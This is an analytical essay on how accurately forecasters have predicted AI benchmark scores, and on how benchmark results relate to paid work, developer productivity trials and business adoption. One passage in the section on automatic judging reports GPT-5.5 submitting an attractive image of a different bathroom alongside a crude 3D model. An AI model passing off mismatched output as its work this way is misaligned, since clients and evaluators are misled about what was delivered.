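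*AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress published in April 2025, missed by more. It predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). That is a gain of 2.5 points, less than a fifth of the predicted 13. The 72% was probably o3's score, in which case part of the error was in the starting figure. But scores that counted under the survey's rules had reached 70% by May, and reaching 85% within a few months would still have required a large jump.

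The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The estimate depends on the averaging method and the baseline. The project averaged its results by category because 7 of its 15 predictions concerned computing power; a plain average gives 75%. Progress on METR's 80% time horizon ran at 66% of the pace in the project's original graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in a typical curve from the model behind the scenario.

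The survey's largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where the median forecast of 62% was 20 points too low. The organisers had told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Rising from 35% to 62% in a year would mean tripling the odds of success. Tripling the odds from 45% gives 71%, so the outdated figure could account for almost half of the error. Cybench also has only 39 tasks, so the final score of 82% (32 tasks solved) has a standard error of about 6 points.

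Because everyone started from the same figures, adding more respondents could do little to correct them. In February 2025, Metaculus showed forecasts from only three or four people on copies of several survey questions:

| Question | Three or four people on Metaculus | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.3% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 52.3% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62.3% | 62% | 82% |
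| Revenue of three AI companies | $19.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The handful of forecasters came closer than the survey on two questions, did worse on one and made almost the same error on Cybench. They had seen a few more weeks of news, so the comparison slightly favors them.

### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The survey also covered the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its models. Under the company's 2023 rules, each model had a level from low to critical in four areas. Respondents gave the chance that some model would reach a higher level by the end of 2025 than OpenAI's best model had at the time:

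| Risk area | Level to reach | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Acting autonomously | Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | Void, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The average Brier score for the three settled questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. But this depends on a debatable ruling on the weapons question. OpenAI replaced its risk categories in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question ambiguous. It later resolved as Yes because, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition. Without that question, the average is 0.14, which would be a good result. Epoch AI thinks respondents mainly underestimated how much models could help people without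 expertise in biology.

Respondents did worst on revenue. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the actual figure, a combined $30.4 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They may have confused annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) with the total for the year. But only 2 of the 33 written explanations clearly made this mistake, and most people seem to have multiplied the starting figure by an expected growth rate. Even Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third overall, expected only about $17 billion. *AI 2027*, which had been too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, predicted $18 billion for OpenAI alone, and the actual figure was about $20 billion.

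Public concern grew more slowly than expected. Before the survey, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the result was 0.625%. Some respondents had expected job losses and safety worries to push the figure above 5%. The same respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, so a general tendency to expect too much or too little of AI can't explain their errors.

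### Early signs for 2026

AI Digest's 2026 survey, announced in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), collected forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how far AI speeds up work. It closed on 25 January 2026. The forecasts are for the whole year, so nobody can grade them fully before January 2027.

Some individual forecasts already allow a rough check. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who had since joined METR, withdrew her forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) and raised it to more than 100 hours by December.

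METR's estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on results from individual tasks. Nineteen of these would take a person longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Her original forecast may never be properly resolved because of METR's 16-hour limit.

Her January forecast for Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has held up better than her forecast for the other measure, which looks far too low. She predicted a top score of 169 by the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had 167 in September. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the top score would reach about 171 by the end of December, 2 points above her forecast.

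The AI Futures Project revised its views in the same direction as Cotra. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it reported that coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months, soon after it had found that progress in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it gave less weight to time horizons than to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

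### The expert panel

AI Digest's respondents had chosen to take part in a survey about fast AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is broader. Its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark whose organisers keep adding new problem sets. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the set from the third quarter of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, this result means the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher, even if scores on later sets are lower.

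The forecast was wrong, but the size of the error is less certain. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14% corresponds to two problems, so the difference is three problems. The question also counts the best result on any set, so luck can raise the score. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 16% of the time. With four different sets, it would do so at least once about half the time.

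According to a summary of the panel's first forecasts, 23% of the experts predicted that AI systems would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Before anyone calls the panel wrong, they would need to know the exact threshold for saturation and which problems count. Epoch AI added a fourth, harder tier in the summer of 2025, and a system might reach the ceiling on the three original tiers well before the fourth, or on the fourth tier first once the faulty problems are removed.

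Past scores suggest that the experts were too cautious. Even the slower estimate of progress in 2025, from o3's 24% to 40.7%, would take the original tiers to 90% in the first half of 2029 if the odds kept growing at the same rate. (The 23% is a share of experts, so it doesn't show what probability any of them had in mind.)

The panel also began forecasting METR's time horizon in spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Those forecasts are subject to the same measurement limit as Cotra's.

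The institute also described three scenarios for AI by 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match. It reported the answers as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Two critics on an online forum noticed the discrepancy.

Suppose an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at $p$. If it happens, the expert expects a share $a$ of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, a share $b$. The expected share is then

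$$pa + (1-p)b.$$

An answer of 23% means that $p$ is about 12% if $a$ is 80% and $b$ is 15%, but about 33% if $a$ is 60% and $b$ is 5%. Some respondents probably overlooked the distinction and gave their own probability. At least one superforecaster on the panel said he had done so.

The institute corrected its report in December 2025 and now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. A staff member defended the question, arguing that experts may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count their votes. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but also asking each expert how probable they thought the scenario was would have avoided the confusion. The error doesn't affect the panel's benchmark forecasts.

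### How much the record can prove

The table of tournament results seems to show the superforecasters failing badly. If the four AI outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of their probabilities,

$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023 \approx 0.00003,$$

or about 1 in 32,000. For the experts it would be about 1 in 500. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally in 2022 should then favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

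The outcomes weren't independent, though. Better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks and also made olympiad gold possible. If a single cause were behind all four outcomes, the probability of all four happening could have been as high as 2.3% under the superforecasters' forecasts and 8.6% under the experts'. The evidence would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The actual ratio is probably somewhere between this one and the one that assumes independence.

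The same applies to the 2025 survey. If $n$ forecast errors all have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, their average is about as informative as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the five benchmarks are worth 1.7 independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but Epoch AI notes that scores on the five tend to rise together. A thousand additional respondents wouldn't help, because they would be forecasting the same year. If reasoning models had improved more slowly in 2025, most of the forecasts that now look good would have been too high together.

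A forecasting record also depends on who takes part. Most of AI Digest's respondents already expected rapid progress, which is what happened in 2025. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner (the small difference was not significant, $p = 0.39$), which is a partial check on this effect. But even those who expected them later had read AI Digest's newsletter or seen its posts, and probably few of them thought AI had stalled.

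People also tend to forecast benchmarks that AI systems can't yet pass but might soon, and they may write more about surprising results than about forecasts that came true. Both habits could make it look as if forecasters underestimate AI progress more often than they do.

### Whether forecasts are still too low

The errors are easier to compare in odds than in percentage points. The last column below shows the odds of the actual score divided by the odds of the forecast, so a number above 1 means forecasters underestimated progress.

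| Forecast for | Forecasters | Benchmark | Actual odds divided by forecast odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Hypermind | MATH | 7.0 |
| June 2022 | Hypermind | MMLU | 1.6 |
| Mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified | 0.5 |
| End of 2025 | AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified | 0.6 |
| End of 2025 | AI Digest survey | FrontierMath | 1.0 |
| End of 2025 | AI Digest survey | OSWorld | 1.8 |
| End of 2025 | AI Digest survey | Cybench | 2.8 |
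| 2026 | Expert panel | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | At least 3.0 |

Underestimation seems to have shrunk among people who follow AI closely. The expert panel still underestimated progress at the end of 2025, but forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. No study has tracked the same people on comparable questions over this period, so it isn't clear whether forecasters learned from 2022 or the later surveys attracted more optimistic people. The expert panel may eventually settle this, because it surveys the same group repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly recommends frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and markets.

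The starting score may matter as much as the year. Forecasters underestimated results most on tests where systems had solved few problems, such as MATH (6.9%) and the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. FrontierMath fits this pattern if only the respondents who answered before o3 are counted. The best score was then 2%, and their forecasts were too low by a factor of about five or six. Both overestimates were on SWE-bench Verified, where systems already solved more than half of the problems. Its ceiling may also have been lower than people thought. If OpenAI's later audit is right and the ceiling is near 84%, no system could have legitimately reached the survey's forecast of 88%.

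When the score on a test is 5%, a forecaster should therefore allow for a large jump within a year, even if past scores have barely moved. The score on the invented test is already 60%, and past forecast errors at that level are no reason to raise the 53% estimate but, if anything, a reason to recheck the answer key.

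## From a benchmark score to useful work

Even an accurate benchmark forecast can mislead someone who wants to know when AI systems will do useful work. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which leaves newer models little room to do better. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) also reports that the model scored 18.1% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks that require software tools. A company considering giving office work to AI would need the AutomationBench score, which no one could have inferred from the GPQA Diamond score.

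### Two tests of paid work

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 come closer to useful work than an exam does. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. Experts compare the AI system's document with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie.

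*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, including jewellery designs, floor plans and advertising videos. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| System | GDPval, wins or ties | Remote Labor Index, automation rate |
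|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | 47% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 15.8% |

The GDPval figures for the launch come from CoinGeek, those for GPT-5.2 from Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), and those for GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. The automation rates come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

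GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in about six comparisons out of seven on GDPval but failed 15 projects out of 16 on the Remote Labor Index. The results differ partly because GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index includes many projects with video, sound and 3D models, which AI systems handle less well. The harness also limited the systems. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop provided, so the systems had to use weaker free programs.

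The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success on the index does not fall as projects get longer. Length therefore probably doesn't explain the difference in scores, even though the freelance projects took people 29 hours on average and the GDPval tasks took seven. AI systems can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music that a professional writes down quickly. A forecast of METR's time horizon therefore can't be converted into a forecast of this index.

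GDPval scores may also partly reflect how the output looks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons when the output was a PowerPoint file but only 14% when it was plain text. The model may be better at slides, or the experts may have rewarded polish that a paying customer would care less about.

Neither series is easy to extend. OpenAI's tables for GPT-5.6 rate models against each other instead of comparing them with human work, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* omits GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% (6 projects to 38) reflects both better models and a better harness. The spending limit rose from $30 a project to $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent now criticises the work before submission. With 240 projects, the 15.8% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The Decoder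 reported the same result as 16.1%, so a contract with a threshold of 16% could have led to a dispute. The scores date from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so the best current system probably does better.

### Work that a program can't check

Benchmark designers like tasks with a clear goal and an automatic check, as in SWE-bench Verified, because they can test many models cheaply. Much paid work has no such check. A client who orders a floor plan wants it to be correct, but also to look right and suit the building.

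The Center for AI Safety tried to build an automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index. This was an AI agent that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. Its developers set its strictness so that it passed about 3% of the work of four older models, as human evaluators had. They then tried it on newer ones:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
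| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model of a bathroom, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a different bathroom. An AI judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and AI agents are still bad at operating 3D software. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as humans did (a correlation of 0.90), so it is good enough for a contract on which model leads. A contract on whether any model reaches 15% needs human evaluators, because the judge's scores would have triggered a payout for two models that were far below 15%.

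### Success rates and the cost of review

A buyer who can't tell in advance which jobs an AI system will get wrong has to check all of them. Let $H$ be the price of having a person do the job, $c$ the cost of running the AI system, $r$ the cost of checking its work, and $p$ the chance that the work is acceptable. If the buyer tries AI first and hires a person whenever it fails, the expected cost is $c + r + (1-p)H$. This is less than $H$ only if

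$$pH > c + r.$$

The average price of a project in the Remote Labor Index was about $633. With Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, trying AI first saves an average of $100 per project before the cost of the attempt. A buyer who spends the full $150 allowed per attempt therefore loses money even before paying for someone to check the result, though the typical attempt may cost less. At a success rate of 85%, the saving would be $538, enough to cover the attempt and a good deal of checking.

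Buyers can get better results than these averages by choosing which jobs to give AI. At the index's launch, AI systems did best at sound effects, logos, report writing and finding data. A company that orders only logos may find AI worthwhile long before the overall rate reaches 50%, so a forecast for freelance work as a whole can be far too pessimistic for one kind of work.

Unattended use requires much higher success rates. A system that gets each task right 85% of the time will complete a job of five consecutive tasks only $0.85^5 \approx 44\%$ of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of long professional workflows, with a pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%. The gap suggests that the system often does most of a job without finishing it. Such partial work is nearly worthless unless someone is willing to complete it.

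Some of this repair work now goes to freelancers. In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 36.6% of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to fix or finish something AI had produced, and 28.7% said clients had asked for lower rates because AI could do the work more cheaply.

### Familiar tasks and missing context

A model may score well on a test because it has practised on similar tasks. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and built a second version from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score dropped from 100% on the original to 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, so practice may not explain the whole drop. The lower scores are still the better guide for a security team, because it has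 to deal with newly discovered flaws.

GDPval has a milder form of the same problem. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of its tasks are set at a time that is now in the past. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

Most tests also supply exactly what a system needs. At work, an employee has to find the right version of a file, know which customer is difficult and remember what the boss rejected last year. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, imitates some of this by mixing the relevant documents with unrelated ones. In February 2026 its top score was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval, even though the APEX-Agents tasks took people only about two hours. The unrelated documents may explain the lower score, but the designers had also revised the tasks to make them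 harder for AI.

None of the three benchmarks lets the system ask the client a question or respond to feedback. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even systems with perfect scores would not replace the people who do these jobs, but that those people would spend more of their time delegating and checking work.

### The METR trial

The best-known evidence that good benchmark scores may not help in practice comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The trial recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the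 code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. With the best public harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already solve 62% of SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% shorter |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

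The confidence interval for the measured increase in time runs from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but every group's forecast was well outside that range. The experts had received detailed information about the projects and participants. The programmers' estimates were still wrong after they had done the work, which makes surveys of how much time AI saves hard to trust.

An earlier trial at Google had found the opposite. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI shortened it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The two results are compatible, because someone starting an unfamiliar task has more to gain from AI than someone who knows a million lines of code well and must meet strict quality standards. Becker and colleagues also mention an experiment with a 56%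 gain, in which programmers wrote a very basic web server, and the model's training data probably included hundreds of those.

The trial had only 16 participants, and its models are long out of date. METR began a larger one in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who returned from the first trial (the interval runs from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (from 15% shorter to 9% longer), but both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect.

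METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people who gained most from AI dropped out. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

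A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the new programmers would have spent a quarter of their time on the tasks they held back, and AI halves the time for those. The overall saving is then

$$0.75 \times 4\% + 0.25 \times 50\% = 15.5\%,$$

almost four times the measured one. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some support for this in METR's data. The saving was 6% across all submitted tasks but 12% on those that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

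METR (2026) also ran a survey, in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Those programmers believed tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, but the tasks actually took 1.19 times as long, an error of a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated their speed-up by the same factor, they were working about twice as fast, not three times.

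### More code, few more releases

Even when AI speeds up work, customers may not benefit. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

One explanation is that writing code is only part of producing software. If coding takes up a share $s$ of the work and AI makes it $k$ times faster, the whole job becomes

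$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

times faster. An increase of 180% means $k = 2.8$. Releases would then rise by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work, with the rest going to design, testing and decisions that AI had not accelerated. No amount of further progress in coding alone could raise releases by more than about 56% in that case.

The true share could be quite different, because counts of code are a poor measure of work done. Becker and colleagues point out that AI may produce longer code that does the same thing, and that programmers may split a change into smaller pieces. Either way, a forecast of software releases based on coding activity would have been far off, and a forecast of downloads would have been even further off.

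### Slow adoption

Companies also need time to start using a model that works. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it turned access off by default for corporate customers, so their administrators had to enable it. The public version also refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks that the model can do, so customers at launch did not get all of the ability reflected in its ExploitBench score.

AI adoption varies widely from place to place. In February 2026, some of METR's programmers were refusing to work without AI, while Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote roughly 4% of the code changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. Inside OpenAI, use of AI agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold in the six months before July. A forecast for programmers at an AI laboratory may therefore need almost no allowance for delay, while a forecast for hospitals or law firms may need to allow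 for years.

People may also use AI in ways the forecaster didn't expect. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies profit from AI-related work, but if the finding is right, someone who measured AI's usefulness by how many freelance jobs disappeared would have looked for the wrong sign.

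### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Two results from biology show how much performance on a test can differ from performance in practical work. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters when an AI system would match a top team of virologists on a written test of practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

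The forecasters badly underestimated AI's performance on the test, but that doesn't show they also underestimated how much AI would help an amateur, because knowing the answer to a written problem evidently isn't the same as getting an experiment to work. Epoch AI comes close to inferring the second error from the first when it cites research in which forecasters underestimated the help that AI gives in biology. But in a trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet, and there was no significant difference in their success.

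AI may still have made a difference that the trial was too small to detect. With about 75 people in each group, a trial has only about an even chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 10% without AI to 22% with it. The trial also used models that are now more than a year old. The two results are consistent if models became able to answer expert questions before they could guide a beginner through hands-on work, but they don't show how long that gap lasts.

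### Evidence that usefulness came sooner than expected

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that models become impressive at the rate optimists predict but useful at the slower rate sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks AI Digest's 2025 survey largely supports him, except that respondents predicted only about half the revenue that the AI companies went on to earn. The respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, so general scepticism doesn't easily explain this underestimate.

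The METR programmers are evidence of the same kind. They turned down $50 an hour for work of their own choosing because half of it would have been without AI. People can overestimate how much time a tool saves them, as the first trial proved, but they don't usually give up money for a tool that is no use to them. (They may also value it for making the work more pleasant, which a stopwatch misses.)

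Scores on some tests of practical work have also risen very quickly. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success grew more than sevenfold in about eight months, faster than on most benchmarks in the 2025 survey. On AutomationBench, the best OpenAI score rose from 18.1% in July 2026 to 41.4% in September. GPQA Diamond scores rose only from 94.6% to 96.0% over the same two months, so a forecaster who watched only that saturated test would have seen little change.

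This evidence is consistent with the trials, because revenue can grow through millions of small uses in which a person checks everything, even while very few jobs run unattended. It also means that a forecaster shouldn't simply add several years to every benchmark date, since the delay depends on the kind of usefulness the question is about.

### Converting one forecast into the other

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AI systems will saturate a benchmark of bookkeeping tasks by the end of 2027. An accounting firm wants to know something else, namely whether by the end of 2028 an AI system will do at least half of its real bookkeeping jobs so well that clients accept them without corrections. The forecaster puts the chance of this at 30% if the benchmark saturates on time and 5% if it doesn't. As with the robotics contract, the overall chance is the average of these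 two figures, weighted by how likely each case is:

$$0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.25.$$

An 80% forecast about the test has become a 25% forecast about the work. The answer depends mostly on the 30%:

| Chance of useful work if the test saturates | Chance of useful work overall |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 70% | 57% |

By comparison, raising the benchmark forecast from 80% to 90% moves the final answer only from 25% to 27.5%. A forecaster's time is therefore better spent estimating the 30% than refining the S-curve.

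Past cases are a reasonable place to start. Suppose the forecaster finds eight earlier benchmarks, each with a comparable work threshold in the same field, and systems met the threshold within a year of saturation in two of them. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a common correction for small samples, gives $3/10$, or 30%. With only eight cases, a 90% range for the true rate runs from about 10% to 55%, which puts the final answer between 9% and 45%. The forecaster also has to choose the cases before looking up the outcomes, or the selection will favour their existing view.

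Trends on a test of paid work can narrow the range. If the odds of success on the Remote Labor Index keep growing at the pace of its first eight months, the automation rate will reach 50% around February 2027. That pace supports a probability well above 30% that the rate will reach 50% by the end of 2028. The trend should be discounted somewhat because it includes a one-time improvement in the harness and starts from only six successful projects. It is also only indirect evidence for the accounting firm, since hardly any of the index resembles bookkeeping.

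The firm can get better evidence from its own work. It might plan a pilot for mid-2027 with 100 recent jobs, and count it as a success if clients accept at least 40 of the AI system's results. Suppose such a success has an 80% chance if the firm is going to meet its threshold and a 25% chance if it isn't. A successful pilot would then raise the 30% to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.25} = 58\%,$$

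and a failed one would lower it to 10%. If the benchmark forecast stays at 80%, the overall chance becomes 47% or 9%. Few other pieces of evidence could move the forecast so far for so little money.

The METR trials offer some lessons for designing the pilot. The firm should assign jobs to AI at random from a complete list, because staff may otherwise withhold the ones they care about. It should record the hours spent, including time for checking and repairs, rather than rely on estimates. It should also let the system work with the firm's actual files, since specially tidied files would turn the pilot into another benchmark.

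The delay between a suitable model's release and a firm's use of it is worth estimating separately. If the model appears only in December 2027 and a firm needs nine months to buy it, test it and connect it to its accounts, three months remain before the deadline. A firm that already uses an earlier version and can switch in a week has almost the whole year. For the same benchmark date, a forecaster could reasonably give the first firm a 15% chance of meeting the deadline and the second a 45% chance.

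The 5% makes sense if the benchmark fails to saturate because the systems are still bad at bookkeeping. But it might also fail to saturate because the answer key contains mistakes or because nobody publishes a qualifying score, and neither problem would stop a firm from using the systems. If faulty questions were the only reason the benchmark might not saturate, the 5% should rise to 30%, and the final estimate would be 30% whatever the forecast for the benchmark.

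## Forecasting economic use directly

The accounting firm could skip the benchmark and ask forecasters about paid use directly, so they would no longer have to guess how test scores translate into work. But the outcome would then come from surveys and company accounts, which often appear late and can change for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. The US Census Bureau's figure for the share of American firms using AI rose from about 9% in mid-2025 to 17.3% that November, largely because the Bureau had changed the question.

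### AI companies' revenue

Revenue shows that customers are paying, which no test score can do, but AI Digest's respondents badly underestimated it for 2025.

As long as the leading companies are private, forecasters depend on announcements and leaks. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), published on 29 September, relied on unnamed sources. On 13 August, The Business Times had put OpenAI's figure at over $40 billion. An increase of up to 75% in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two figures may measure different things.

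The definition of revenue matters even when the accounts are sound. Suppose a company's revenue is $2 billion in January and grows 8% a month. Its December revenue, multiplied by twelve, is $56 billion, but its revenue for the year is $38 billion. A contract therefore has to name the measure, the month and the document that settles it. It should also state whether sales through a cloud partner count in full or only after the partner's share is deducted. Audited quarterly accounts would make most of this easier if Anthropic or OpenAI goes public.

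Prices also affect revenue. If a company halves its price and customers use twice as much, its revenue stays the same.

Traders can already bet on when Anthropic will go public and at what valuation, but exchange contracts on AI companies' revenue are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its expert panel about valuation per employee at top AI companies, which was $14.2 million in late 2025. The median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030, but saw a 25% chance of $13 million or less in 2026. A fall in share prices could cause that drop even if AI use didn't decline.

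### The share of firms using AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is probably the best public source on adoption. The Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). Results come out on alternate Thursdays, so a contract on them could settle within weeks. Results for more detailed questions take longer. The Bureau finished collecting answers to a special set of AI questions on 8 February 2026 and published the results on 7 May (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026).

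Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to "any of its business functions", according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). A bakery that uses a chatbot to write job adverts could reasonably answer No to the old question and Yes to the new one. Someone who bet in early 2025 that fewer than 15% of firms would use AI by the end of the year could have lost because of the new wording, even if they were right about the trend.

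Since the change, the share has risen from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart by Kent Applied, which sells AI services to hospitals. At that pace, growth from July to November 2025 would account for only about 3 of the 8 points between the old and new figures.

The series may have a second break. Kent Applied's chart, which covers only the period since November 2025, starts a separate line where the Bureau reworded the question. Willison also reports that the Bureau has come into conflict with a September 2026 executive order on "Super Intelligence", though the effect on the survey is unconfirmed. A contract on this figure should quote the exact question and state what happens if the Bureau changes it.

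The answer also depends on how surveys count firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms in the special survey used AI, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. By October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. That is almost four times the Census figure, but the two surveys covered different populations and used different questionnaires.

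The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. So even if a forecast that 50% of firms will use AI proves correct, AI may be doing very little of those firms' work.

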